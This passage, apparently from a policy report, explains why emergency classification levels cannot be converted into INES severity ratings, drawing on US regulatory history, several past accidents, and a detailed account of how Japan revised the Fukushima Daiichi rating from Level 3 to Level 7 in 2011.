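The IAEA's most similar worked example supports the same result. A tornado damages a plant's transmission lines, and the plant's diesel generators fail to supply the essential equipment. Four hours after the reactor shuts down, the plant loses all power for 30 minutes, but natural water circulation keeps the core cool. The IAEA judges this cooling only just adequate and rates the event Level 3. It also gives Level 3 to a complete blackout caused by a fire, during which staff cooled the reactor with diesel fire pumps.

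Level 2 would be defensible if the plant had protection that the example doesn't mention, such as a portable pump that could have taken over from the steam-driven one. Raters can give credit for equipment outside the normal safety systems, but only if they know it was in working order during the event, and a listing in the emergency plan doesn't establish that.

If the second generator had kept running, the event would probably have been rated Level 1 or 2, assuming the plant's operating limits allowed it to run for a while with one generator out of service.

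A provisional rating at 13:05, when the director declared a General Emergency, would also have been Level 3. If power had stayed off and more than a few per cent of the fuel had melted, the rating would have risen to Level 5, even if the containment had stayed intact.

### Who rates an event, and when

Each country's National Officer posts its ratings on an IAEA-supported website. If a transport event involves several countries, they agree on which one will submit the rating form. The form explains how the raters reached their result, so that officers in other countries can check the reasoning. People outside the system can't see the form, but they can see the level and a plain-language description. The IAEA keeps events on the public list for 12 months.

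Participation is voluntary, so the IAEA strongly encourages countries to meet its 24-hour target but does not require it. Some parts of a rating take longer than a day. Laboratories may need time to measure a release, and it is often hard to tell straight after an event whether poor attitudes to safety contributed to it. Countries can issue a provisional rating first and settle these points in the final one.

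The NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), an internal directive approved in January, sets out the current US rules and timetable. The NRC evaluates every event reported to its operations centre, except medical ones. For an event at a power plant, staff in its reactor regulation office work out the level, and the office's director, a deputy or a delegate approves it. The proposed rating then goes to the US National Officer, usually within 48 hours.

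Those 48 hours start when the responsible staff decide they can share the report, which may be some time after the event. If they need longer to establish the consequences, they send a provisional rating. When the NRC reports a Level 0 or Level 1 event because of international interest, its commissioners first get three business days to review the form, so the report can take longer to reach the IAEA than one about a more serious event.

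### Revisions since 2008

Work on replacing the 2008 manual has gone on for years. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations met to review a draft (IAEA, 2018). The draft took account of the Fukushima accident and updated the technical data and terminology. It also added a chapter on using INES in public communication, because information officers had found the scale difficult to use.

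In January 2026, the NRC still used the 2008 edition as its handbook for rating events. New technical data won't necessarily change many results, because the factors for converting releases are rounded to one significant figure. In 2008, the IAEA expected updates to the underlying dose data to have little effect on those factors.

A change in the rating method could matter more. The IAEA acknowledges that some past events might be rated differently under the latest rules, but it advises against applying those rules retroactively. An old rating therefore reflects the method in use at the time, so comparing the ratings of events decades apart is less exact than it appears.

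## Why an emergency class cannot be converted into an INES level

An emergency class has no fixed INES equivalent, so a Site Area Emergency, for example, does not always mean Level 4. The table compares the two schemes, following US practice where countries differ.

| | Emergency class | INES level |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The plant's operators or its emergency director | The country where the event happened. In the US, NRC staff work out the level and a senior official approves it. |
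| On what evidence | Preset observable conditions, including signs of what is likely to happen next | The release, the doses, the damage to the fuel, and the safety provisions that failed |
| By when | Within 15 minutes of clear indications | No binding deadline. The IAEA encourages countries to share significant events within 24 hours and to settle the final rating within six months. |
| What follows automatically | The plant notifies state and local authorities and staff go to their posts. In a General Emergency, predetermined protective actions begin. | No protective action. The NRC sends ratings of Level 2 or above to the IAEA. |
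| How the result changes | Staff raise or end the class as conditions change, and retract it if there was no emergency. | A final rating replaces the provisional one, with an explanation of any difference. |

The last row shows one reason conversion is awkward. In the power-loss example, staff declared all four classes in about three hours, and each was correct at the time. The event as a whole has one INES level, so anyone converting between the schemes would first have to decide which of the four classes to convert.

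The IAEA rejects substitution in both directions, for several reasons.

### Protecting people takes facts that INES leaves out

Officials considering an evacuation need to know the weather, how many people live nearby and whether those people can get out. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) lists these among the factors in a response decision, along with the state of the plant and the radiation levels. An INES rating takes account of only some of these factors, mainly the last two.

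Suppose two plants have the same accident. People near one have clear roads and time to leave before any release, but a blizzard has closed the roads near the other, so people there are safer indoors. The right protective action differs, but the INES level is the same.

Emergency classes do not depend on the number of residents or the state of the roads either, but a class starts a plan written for a particular site. The planners have already studied the local population and evacuation routes, and officials can adjust the plan during an emergency. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, state response directors can extend protective actions beyond the planning zones.

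A government could in principle write similar plans for each INES level, so the case against this depends on whether the level would be available in time.

### The size of the release is unknown when people have to act

Ratings above Level 5 depend in practice on the size of the release, which can be very hard to measure directly. There is no direct way to measure how much radioactive material has escaped from the fuel. The IAEA encourages countries to estimate both with computer models, which use the condition of the plant or samples from outside it. It expects these models to support a rating once measurements can confirm their results, usually after the situation has stabilised.

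The IAEA warns against using the same models to decide where to protect people. Urgent protective actions work best before a release or shortly after it starts, but control-room operators cannot predict the timing, size or duration of most severe releases. A release may also continue for days and leave a complicated pattern of contamination.

Better instruments would not solve this problem, because the best time to move people is before a release, when even a perfect instrument would measure zero. In the power-loss example, the INES level would have stayed at 3 until the fuel was damaged, however certain everyone was that damage was coming.

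Some American EALs use projected doses, but staff can also classify an event by the state of the barriers, without estimating a release. The use of projected doses therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the IAEA's warning.

### Precautions are a poor guide to severity

Rating an event by the response to it also fails, because precautions can turn out to be unnecessary and, as the IAEA points out, emergency plans vary between countries. If evacuation counted towards the INES level, the same accident would get a higher rating in a country with more cautious plans.

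An earlier scale did allow the response to influence the rating. *Event Severity Scales for Commercial Power Reactor Facilities* (Taylor, 1989) described, for the NRC's commissioners, the six-level scale that France was then testing. Its Level 5 covered accidents with considerable releases, such as Windscale, and accidents that only threatened a release, if the threat was serious enough to justify protective measures outside the site. France's example of the second kind was Three Mile Island. INES also puts that accident at Level 5, but because of the melted fuel.

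Counting evacuations could also discourage them. The IAEA has found that when plant operators use INES levels as performance indicators, they may come under pressure to justify lower ratings. If an evacuation raised the level, officials worried about the headlines would probably feel similar pressure to keep it low, and they could do so by not evacuating people.

### Could a quick provisional rating do both jobs?

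A regulator might publish a provisional INES rating within the first hour and let the emergency services act on it.

Under the IAEA's 2008 manual, a provisional INES rating is expected to reflect mainly what has happened so far. The 2014 guidance instead calls for the best possible judgement of "what the final outcome will be", so a rating made this way could include a forecast, as an emergency class does.

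The forecast would often be too vague to act on. The IAEA later concluded that the evidence from the first days at Fukushima supported only a range from Level 3 to Level 7. A Level 3 event may need no off-site protective action, while a Level 7 event very likely calls for evacuation. In such cases, the IAEA suggests saying that the event is "at least Level 3" and focusing on what is being done to protect people. That description is honest, but a local official could not use it to decide whether to evacuate a town.

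The two tasks also require different levels of certainty. A director who thinks the core is about to melt should declare a General Emergency, even if the plant may still recover, because a late declaration could leave people in the path of a release. INES raters have reasons to wait. The IAEA warns that revising a provisional rating in either direction damages trust, and that frequent changes give the impression that nobody understands the situation. It recommends that raters issue a final rating only when they are confident it will not change.

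The IAEA's suggested answers for press conferences distinguish the emergency class from the INES rating. A spokesperson explaining why there is no INES rating yet can reply that the plant has declared a site or general emergency and that people are already receiving instructions. The rating may follow in a later report.

INES ratings would be faster if a regulator set thresholds in advance and let staff rate what was about to happen, but INES would then be an emergency classification scheme with different names for the classes. Someone would still have to work out afterwards how serious the accident had been.

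### Would one scale be less confusing than two?

When other countries were developing INES, the NRC's staff worried that Americans would have to deal with two scales. Taylor, then the staff's acting head, saw a major advantage in the US system's use of the same classes to guide the response and inform the public. A separate severity scale could cause the confusion it was meant to prevent. Taylor wanted any such scale to match the emergency classes, or at least be consistent with them.

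Another question was who would assign the INES levels. Plants could do it fastest, but the public might suspect a conflict of interest, and different plants might rate similar events differently. The NRC expected to need several days to do it itself.

Emergency classes are useful to the public mostly as a guide to what to do. According to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2022), the public will not have to do anything in an Unusual Event and probably will not have to in an Alert. At the next class, sirens will sound if people need to take protective action. The leaflet calls both an Unusual Event and an Alert a "minor problem", so residents learn little about how the two differ in severity. People abroad may learn even less, because the IAEA uses some of the same class names differently.

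The NRC eventually joined INES on a trial basis and took care to keep the two schemes separate. The NRC (1992) told plants that it would rate only events classed as an Alert or higher. It would wait about a week after an event ended before assigning a level, partly to avoid confusion with the emergency class, and it did not plan to issue press releases about the ratings. The NRC (1993) said in a press release that it would continue to use the four classes to inform the American public.

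The NRC staff later became more positive about INES. In *Expanded NRC Participation in the Use of the International Nuclear Event Scale*, Travers (2001) reported that using both schemes had caused no apparent confusion, and recommended screening every reported event for an INES rating. The NRC widened its participation the following year.

This is only weak evidence that the public can cope with two scales. The ratings came late and with little publicity, so few Americans probably noticed them. None of the 20 events Travers counted between 1995 and March 2001 was rated above Level 2. The NRC has not had to explain an emergency class and a high INES level to frightened residents on the same day.

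The same figures show why a single scale would also cause confusion. Of the 20 events, three were Level 2, four were Level 1, eight were Level 0 and five were outside the scale. Plants had declared an Alert or higher in 18 of the 20, so at least 11 of those declared emergencies were at Level 0 or outside the scale.

If the NRC had treated every Alert as Level 2, it would have had to tell other countries that many events with no safety significance were "incidents", which would have made INES less informative. Otherwise, it would have had to persuade plants to declare fewer Alerts, which would have weakened the early preparation that Alerts are for.

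### Two proposals to link the schemes

A regulator could keep both schemes and publish a fixed conversion between them. Taylor suggested in 1989 that the NRC could do this for international communication.

The nuclear industry made a more detailed proposal in July 2002, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting with the NEI on the International Nuclear Event Scale* (2002). NEI wanted to redefine the fuel-damage criteria for three INES levels to match its own EALs, with thresholds based on how much of the material collected in the gaps inside the fuel rods had escaped.

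The last column of the table compares these thresholds with the IAEA's 2008 manual. It uses the manual's estimate that failure of half the fuel rods, without significant melting, releases about 0.5 per cent of the core's content.

| Proposed INES level | Share of the gap material that has escaped | Matching emergency class | Level for fuel damage in the 2008 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 5 per cent, into the cooling water | Alert | 0 |
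| 4 | About 5 per cent, into the cooling water and then the containment | Site Area Emergency | 0 |
| 5 | More than 20 per cent, into the cooling water and then the containment | General Emergency | 4 |

NEI said it wanted to stop INES from overrating minor fuel leaks, but its thresholds would have rated some leaks higher than the 2008 manual does. This is because, at the Level 5 threshold, NEI treated the containment as potentially lost. It thought this was prudent because that much radioactive material in the containment could have severe consequences if it escaped.

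That is a good reason to move people away, but not to record a Level 5 accident if the containment then holds, because the fuel would be in much better condition than it was at Three Mile Island.

The wording of INES at the time may have encouraged people to link its levels to responses. A chart in NEI's presentation described a Level 6 release as "likely to require full implementation of planned countermeasures". NEI also noted on a slide that the criteria for releases resembled the public protection schemes behind the US classes. The IAEA still mentions protective actions in its current descriptions, but only as an expected consequence of the release.

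### Events where the class and the rating disagree

An emergency class could be converted into an INES level only if the two schemes ranked events in the same order, and two American events show that they do not.

On 15 February 2000, a steam generator tube ruptured at Indian Point 2 in New York. Steam generators transfer heat from the reactor's cooling water to a separate water circuit, so the rupture breached one of the three barriers around the fuel. The plant declared an Alert. Travers reported that the NRC rated the event Level 0 on the INES scale.

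On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The hole had not caused an accident, but the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes it as the near-failure of one of the three barriers. The NRC rated it Level 3, and its *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) counts it among the most serious nuclear safety events in US history.

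Davis-Besse does not seem to have declared any emergency class. When NEI met the NRC that July, the NRC had sent the IAEA only two ratings for 2002, one for Davis-Besse and a Level 2 rating for Point Beach, where a single cause could have disabled the backup water supply to the steam generators. At the meeting, NEI complained about events rated Level 2 or 3 that did not meet any American EAL, and argued that such ratings might not warrant an emergency class. Both cases fit that description.

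The plant had a good reason not to declare an emergency. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it had begun a refuelling shutdown on 16 February, so the lid was no longer holding back water at full pressure and emergency teams would have had nothing to do. If the lid had failed while the reactor was running, the loss of cooling water would have required at least an Alert.

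The NRC used its ordinary powers instead. On 13 March it set out the steps it expected from the plant's operator, including getting NRC approval before restarting the reactor (NRC, 2002). It later fined the company more than $5 million. NRC staff were discussing the INES rating by e-mail on 14 March, but the decision about restarting did not have to wait for the rating.

No table for converting emergency classes into INES levels can fit both Indian Point and Davis-Besse. Indian Point had a declared emergency and was rated Level 0, while Davis-Besse was rated Level 3 and apparently had no declared emergency.

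The emergency class and the INES level correspond more closely for the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident began at about 4 a.m., and at 7:24 the plant declared a general emergency, the highest class in the scheme then in use. INES did not yet exist, so the Level 5 rating came more than a decade later.

The evidence for the rating was not available that morning either. High radiation readings were enough to justify the declaration, but engineers did not know how much fuel had melted until they inspected the damaged core in the 1980s.

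The IAEA now advises that a widespread failure to cool the fuel makes Level 5 a better estimate than Level 4, even before anyone knows the extent of the damage. This advice might not have helped at first at Three Mile Island, where, according to the IAEA's account, operators had turned off the emergency water pumps because they thought the system still contained enough water.

The 1987 accident in Goiânia is also Level 5, but there was no plant operator to declare an emergency. For five days, people passed glowing fragments of a broken radiotherapy source among friends and relatives. Someone who became ill suspected the source and took what was left of it to the city's public health department. A local physicist then measured the radiation and evacuated two areas on his own initiative. Eight people developed acute radiation sickness.

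EALs depend on someone watching for preset conditions, and in Goiânia nobody was. INES raters could still classify the accident from the four deaths.

An attack can lead a plant to declare an emergency class, but it has no INES level, even if it causes a large release, because INES excludes attacks. In February 1993, a man drove a car through the gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building. The plant declared a Site Area Emergency while guards searched for the man and for explosives.

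### Warnings and ratings travel separately

Countries agreed on a way to warn each other about nuclear accidents before INES existed. The IAEA's General Conference approved a convention on early notification in September 1986, and the NRC reminded American plants of this when it joined INES.

The IAEA runs a website for these warnings, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Governments' official contact points use it to exchange urgent information during an emergency. The press and the public have no access.

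Emergency classes and INES ratings are easy to confuse because both go through the same website, USIE. National Officers submit INES ratings there, and the system automatically publishes them on the public Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS), where anyone can sign up for e-mail alerts about new events.

The IAEA says that events published on NEWS "do not signal warnings or trigger response actions", although a subscriber could easily mistake such an e-mail for a warning. Official warnings between countries go only through USIE's restricted channels.

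People near an American plant do not depend on either website, because state and local authorities warn them directly. Under the NRC's current timetable, the INES level could easily come two days later, when anyone who had to evacuate should already have left.

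## How the Fukushima ratings changed while the plant did not

On 12 April 2011 Japan raised the INES rating of the Fukushima Daiichi accident from Level 5 to Level 7, the top of the scale. Most of the radioactive release had happened about four weeks earlier, and on the day after the accident began the government had ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. Many people still took the new rating to mean that the plant was getting worse.

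### The decisions and the ratings side by side

At 14:46 on 11 March, an earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and its three running reactors shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power, and within another 15 minutes units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power.

The table shows the emergency decisions alongside the INES ratings issued by Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the plant. The chronology of decisions comes from *The Communication of Information Such as Evacuation Orders* (Hatanaka, Yoshida and colleagues, 2014), and the posting times of the first two ratings come from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. All times are in Japan Standard Time.

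| Date and time | Emergency decision | INES rating (all provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March, 15:42 | TEPCO notifies the government of a station blackout. | |
| 16:45 | TEPCO reports that the emergency cooling systems of units 1 and 2 cannot inject water. | |
| 19:03 | The government declares a nuclear emergency. | |
| 20:50 | Fukushima Prefecture orders evacuation within 2 km. | |
| 21:23 | The government orders evacuation within 3 km and sheltering from 3 to 10 km. | |
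| 12 March, 05:44 | The government orders evacuation within 10 km. | |
| 09:41 | | Level 3 for units 1 and 2 |
| 18:25 | The government orders evacuation within 20 km. | |
| 13 March, 00:05 | | Level 4 for unit 1 |
| 15 March, 11:00 | The government tells people from 20 to 30 km to shelter. | |
| 18 March | | Level 5 for units 1, 2 and 3, each rated separately; Level 3 for unit 4 |
| 25 March | The government recommends voluntary evacuation from 20 to 30 km. | |
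| 11 April | The government announces new evacuation areas beyond 20 km. | |
| 12 April | | Level 7 for units 1, 2 and 3 together |
| 22 April | The government orders people to leave the new areas. | |

Nobody could have based the evacuation and sheltering orders on an INES level, because the level always came later. The first rating appeared almost 13 hours after the first evacuation order. When NISA posted Level 4, everyone within 20 km had been under orders to leave for more than five hours. When it announced Level 5, the sheltering order for the next 10 km was three days old.

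Accounts of the accident sometimes give other dates for the ratings. The Level 4 rating is dated 12 March in universal time, when it was already 13 March in Japan. *NRC's Activities Following the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Accident* (Jones, 2011), a presentation by an NRC adviser, dates the Level 5 rating to 12 March, six days too early.

The government also ordered people to leave the area around Fukushima Daini, a second TEPCO plant about 12 km to the south. The order covered a 3 km radius on the morning of 12 March and 10 km from 17:39. For about three-quarters of an hour after that, both plants had a 10 km evacuation zone. Workers at Daini repaired the seawater pumps and brought the reactors to a cold shutdown, and NISA rated the three affected units Level 3 on the INES scale, four levels below Daiichi's final rating.

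### How officials decided whom to move

Articles 10 and 15 of Japan's Nuclear Emergency Act required TEPCO's two notices. As with emergency classes, preset conditions at the plant triggered them, but neither notice had a protective action attached. After an Article 15 notice, officials had to draft the emergency declaration and the evacuation orders, then brief the prime minister.

Under the plans, computer forecasts would guide those orders. One system would use plant data to predict the release, and another, called SPEEDI, would use that prediction to estimate doses at different places. According to the IAEA, Japan had no arrangement for recommending urgent protective actions based directly on a plant's condition.

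The forecasts failed at the first step because the power loss had cut off the plant data. Staff ran SPEEDI with assumed releases, but officials did not use the results to decide on evacuation. Callen and Homma found in *Lessons Learned in Protection of the Public for the Accident* that officials improvised, using what they knew about the state of the reactors. They ordered the 10 km evacuation after TEPCO failed to vent unit 1's containment as planned. The 20 km order came about three hours after an explosion wrecked that unit's building, and the sheltering order of 15 March came after an explosion at unit 4 and serious damage to unit 2's containment.

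Tetsuro Fukuyama, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, later defended these decisions in The Asahi Shimbun's *Lack of information hampered government's evacuation efforts in Fukushima crisis*. He said the government "only had limited information" but had a clear objective for each order.

Officials were therefore classifying the accident as it happened, but they had no list of EALs and took longer than they should have. Under the IAEA's safety standards, a loss of core cooling was already a General Emergency. NEI's later EAL for losing both AC power and the vital batteries would have required the same class shortly after 16:00. The first evacuation order came at 20:50, four hours after TEPCO's Article 15 notice.

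Callen and Homma blame the delay on the number of approvals needed and the time officials spent working out what the public should do. TEPCO's later computer analysis suggests that water stopped covering the fuel in unit 1 at about 18:10. People living nearby were then at risk for more than two and a half hours before anyone told them to leave, although the orders came before the major uncontrolled release.

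Hatanaka and colleagues are more critical, arguing that people between 3 and 10 km from the plant lost eight hours in which they could have prepared to leave. They also criticise the government's announcement of the nuclear emergency, which said there was "at this time no problem with the reactors themselves" and did not mention that the cooling systems had failed.

Coordination was also poor. The prefecture issued its 2 km order without knowing that the national government would order a 3 km evacuation 33 minutes later. After the accident, Japan made plant conditions the basis for urgent protective actions and stopped recommending the use of dose forecasts for them.

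### Why the rating stopped at Level 5 in March

NISA based its Level 3 rating on defence in depth, after pressure had risen in the containments of units 1 and 2. It raised unit 1 to Level 4 because of the radiation level at the site boundary and the damage to the barriers.

On 18 March the agency gave units 1, 2 and 3 a separate Level 5 each. The IAEA explains that very high radiation readings, including some from the suppression chamber, a part of the containment that holds water, suggested that more than a few per cent of a core's radioactive content had escaped from the fuel, the threshold for Level 5 under the barriers criterion. Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*, reported a narrower reason for unit 1's rating: venting the containments had raised the dose rate at the site boundary above 0.5 mSv an hour.

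The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS and Fukushima Dai-ni* (2011) set out the ratings by criterion:

| Reactors | People and the environment | Barriers and controls | Defence in depth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiichi 1, 2 and 3 | TBD | 5 | 3 | (5) |
| Daiichi 4 | TBD | TBD | 3 | (3) |
| Daini 1, 2 and 4 | – | – | 3 | 3 |

"TBD" ("to be determined") in the first column means that NISA had not yet rated the release from units 1, 2 and 3, so the barriers criterion set the level. Because that criterion cannot give more than 5, the rating could not have been higher even if all three cores had melted completely.

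The rating for unit 4 was even less complete. NISA left two of the three criteria open because the event was ongoing, so the unit's Level 3 reflected only the loss of cooling to its used fuel pool.

NISA put the Daiichi ratings in brackets, but most news reports left them out. The public heard that Fukushima was a Level 5 accident, the same as Three Mile Island. An accurate summary would have been that the damage inside the plant was at Level 5 and that nobody had yet rated the release.

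### The release estimate behind Level 7

In April NISA filled in the missing criterion. It took an analysis of the state of the reactors by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a body that supported the regulator, and used it to estimate how much iodine-131 and caesium-137 had escaped into the air. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) contains the result. With the IAEA's factor of 40 for caesium-137, the sum is:

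(1.3 × 10¹⁷) + 40 × (6.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ Bq

This is about 370,000 TBq, more than seven times the Level 7 boundary of 50,000 TBq. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, made its own estimate by working backwards from measurements of iodine and caesium in the environment. The table compares both estimates with Chernobyl, in TBq of iodine-131 equivalent.

| | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137, multiplied by 40 | Total | Multiple of the Level 7 boundary |
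|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA | 130,000 | 240,000 | 370,000 | 7 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission | 150,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 | 13 |
| Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,200,000 | 104 |

NISA's estimate is 7 per cent of the Chernobyl total and the commission's is 12 per cent, so NISA put the proportion at about 10 per cent. The totals include only two substances, which may be why the Chernobyl figure is slightly below the 5.4 million TBq in the IAEA's manual.

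The two Japanese estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, mostly because the commission's figure for caesium is twice as high. The difference did not affect the rating, because on either estimate the iodine alone or the caesium alone would have been enough for Level 7.

NISA also began treating the three reactors as a single event, but this did not cause the higher rating. At least one reactor must have released a third or more of the 370,000 TBq total, which is over 120,000 TBq and enough to reach Level 7 by itself. Combining the reactors in March would not have raised the rating either, because the barriers criterion would still have capped it at Level 5.

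The INES designers' rule of thumb, that each level stands for an event about ten times as severe as the level below, is for comparing different events. It does not work for one event whose rating moves from one criterion to another. Anyone who applied it to Fukushima could have wrongly concluded that the accident had become a hundred times worse since March. In March, NISA had no estimate of the release, so the new rating did not reflect a hundredfold increase over an earlier figure.

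Most of the release had happened before NISA announced Level 5 on 18 March. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* puts the most serious release to the air at around 15 March, with a general decline afterwards. If NISA had known the total release then, it would probably have gone straight to Level 7.

### New evacuation areas in the same week

On 11 April, the day before the Level 7 announcement, the government said that it would evacuate more places outside the 20 km zone, including the village of Iitate, with about 6,000 inhabitants, Katsurao, Namie and parts of two other municipalities. Because the announcements came a day apart, people could easily have assumed that one decision had led to the other.

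The new areas had a separate basis. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that people there could receive more than 20 mSv over the following year, which is also the criterion in Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Designation of Areas under Evacuation Orders*. That dose depends on the contamination where people live, so a total for the whole plant, such as NISA's 370,000 TBq, does not show which villages' residents need to move.

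The contamination had also been detected earlier. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Station*, an article for health professionals, reports that monitoring on 15 March found more than 150 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) an hour in the south of Iitate. A person outdoors at that dose rate would receive 20 mSv in less than six days, although the rate fell as the iodine decayed. Callen and Homma report that on 30 March the IAEA told Japan that the agency's own evacuation criterion had been exceeded more than 30 km from the plant.

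Even after the announcement, the evacuation was slow. The formal order came on 22 April, relocation began around 15 May, and residents had until the end of May to leave. The people of Iitate waited about two months after the first high readings, so the delay in protecting them was much more serious than the delay in the INES rating. An earlier Level 7 rating would not necessarily have helped them, because the government would still have had to decide which places to evacuate.

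In Arms Control Wonk's *FEPC Info Sheets 4/11, 4/12* (2011), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis roughly estimated that extending the evacuation from 20 to 30 km in every direction would raise the number of displaced people from about 97,000 to 220,000. He suspected that this increase was why the government extended the evacuation only to selected areas.

### How people read the change

Some journalists described the INES level as though it were an alarm. PBS NewsHour reported the change to Level 5 under the headline *Nuclear Alert Level Raised, Official Says Response Should Have Been Quicker* (2011). In April, The Energy Industry Times wrote of a decision to raise the "threat level". Dalton (2011), in *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*, called Level 7 a "major threat", although its official name is "major accident".

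A higher accident rating can simply mean that someone has finished a calculation, whereas a raised alert or threat level suggests that the danger has grown and that people should do something. Kyodo News' *Japan raises accident severity level to 5 in nuclear crisis* (2011) avoids confusing the two by specifying that the "accident severity level" was raised.

Other news made it easier to believe that the plant was deteriorating. On 11 April a strong aftershock cut the power and stopped the pumps that were injecting water into the three damaged reactors. The pumps were running again about 50 minutes later. A TEPCO official said that the leaks had not stopped completely and could eventually exceed those at Chernobyl.

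The second possibility was remote unless something else failed. The Energy Industry Times reported in the same article that the release had fallen to less than 1 TBq an hour. Even if all of that had been caesium-137, it would have taken about another 13 years at that rate to match Chernobyl.

Japanese officials and engineers tried to correct the impression. Three days after the announcement, the Atomic Energy Society of Japan published *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011). It expected many people to misunderstand the news, and explained that conditions at the plant had not changed and radiation levels around it were gradually falling. Ten days after the announcement, Japan's consul general in Atlanta wrote in *INES Scale Reassessment of the Accident* (2011) that the reassessment did not mean the situation had worsened.

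The comparison with Chernobyl was harder to deal with, because Chernobyl was the only other accident at Level 7. NISA's announcement mentioned the 10 per cent figure twice. In *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, Merrifield (2011), a former NRC commissioner who then worked for a nuclear contractor, argued that the two accidents should not have the same rating. He pointed to Fukushima's smaller release and contaminated area, and to Japan's prompt evacuations and food controls.

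The difference in releases is a reasonable basis for criticizing a top level with no upper limit. Japan's evacuations and food controls are a weaker basis, because INES ratings of large releases exclude such responses by design.

Some of the favourable comparisons also overstated how well the response went. World Nuclear News wrote that people had received iodine tablets early and taken them at the right time. The tablets protect the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, but only if people take them before or soon after breathing it in. Callen and Homma found that the national government's advice to take them came on 16 March, too late to be effective.

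They also found no health effects from radiation among the public, but 51 deaths linked to the unsafe evacuation of patients from hospitals and nursing homes. An INES level does not reflect those deaths, because the scale measures radiation and nuclear safety. Anyone who used it to compare the harm Fukushima and Chernobyl did to people would miss a large part of that harm.

### Did Japan understate the accident?

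Foreign experts had put the accident above Level 5 well before April. According to Merrifield, the French regulator, ASN, argued for Level 5 or 6 on 14 March, when Japan's rating was still 4. Soon afterwards, the Electricity Forum's *Radioactivity levels fall after radiation leak* reported ASN's rating as Level 6.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, also favoured Level 6. After NISA announced Level 5, the institute kept to its assessment in Albright and Walrond's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. It objected to rating the reactors one by one, since people nearby faced the combined release from all of them. It also suspected that broken monitoring equipment had missed much of the radiation released in the first few days.

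These points were sound, and later estimates support the conclusion that Level 5 was too low. But the institute gave no figure for the release in becquerels. It partly relied on Japan's repeated expansion of the evacuation zone, which INES raters are supposed to disregard. It also wanted an accurate rating so that the public would have time to take precautions, which INES was not designed to provide.

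Level 6 also turned out to be too low. The foreign experts' rating was closer than NISA's, but they too lacked the information needed to settle the rating.

NISA's defence is strongest for 18 March. The power loss had disabled instruments, some reactor measurements were impossible, and the largest release had happened only about three days earlier. A regulator follows the manual if it leaves a criterion open because it has no data.

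Keeping Level 5 for another 25 days is harder to defend. NISA did not need a precise figure, because the release was so far above the boundary that an estimate five times too low would still have produced Level 7. Japan was also receiving useful data. The results of an American aerial survey arrived on 20 March, and the Nuclear Safety Commission eventually reached its estimate from environmental measurements. Merrifield thought a higher rating should have come a week or two earlier, which seems realistic.

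NISA could also have described its March rating better by using the "at least" wording that the IAEA later recommended. If it had said "at least Level 5", the April announcement would have looked like the completion of an unfinished rating.

There is some evidence that officials played down other aspects of the accident. Hatanaka and colleagues report that NISA spoke of a "core meltdown" on 12 March until unit 1's building exploded. A different team then took over communication and spoke of "core damage" instead. This change is a good reason to distrust the agency's wording that week, but it does not show that NISA held back a release estimate, and anyone who read the rating table could see that the criterion was still open.

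NISA's rating did not determine what other governments told their citizens. On 17 March, the day before NISA rated the accident Level 5, the US embassy told Americans within 80 km of the plant to leave. Jones gives the reasons as limited and uncertain data, the threatened reactors and fuel pools, a possible large release, and a wind turning from the sea towards the land. The NRC did not know the size of the release either, and treated that uncertainty as a reason to act.

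The IAEA later concluded that rating the units separately had caused public and media concern each time a level went up. A single rating for the site would have meant fewer announcements, but it would still have needed a large revision once the release estimate was ready.

### The rating stayed provisional

Level 7 was also provisional. In its April statement, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, NISA left the official rating to an expert subcommittee chaired by Naoto Sekimura of the University of Tokyo. The subcommittee was to decide after investigators had established the causes of the accident and confirmed measures to prevent a recurrence.

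It appears never to have done so. The government abolished NISA in September 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Educational material from Japan's Ministry of the Environment still describes the accident as "provisionally evaluated as Level 7 on April 12, 2011".

This matters little in practice, because a final rating could not be higher, and it could be lower only if the release had been less than about a seventh of NISA's estimate. But Japan seems to have missed altogether the IAEA's six-month target for a final rating of the largest accident since INES was created.

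### The 2013 tank leak

In August 2013 about 300 tonnes of radioactive water leaked from a storage tank at Fukushima Daiichi. The Nuclear Regulation Authority first rated the leak Level 1 and raised the rating to Level 3 later that month.

The rating puzzled the IAEA because there had been similar leaks before. In a paper quoted in South China Morning Post's *Stop sending ‘confusing messages’ on Fukushima, IAEA tells Japan*, the agency pointed out that Japan had not rated them. It suggested that the authorities prepare to explain to the media and the public why they wanted to rate this one.

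The Level 3 rating applied only to the leak and did not replace the Level 7 rating given to the accident in 2011. People who remembered the earlier rating could also have wondered why the site was now at Level 3. The IAEA warned Japan that frequent INES ratings at the site could confuse the public.

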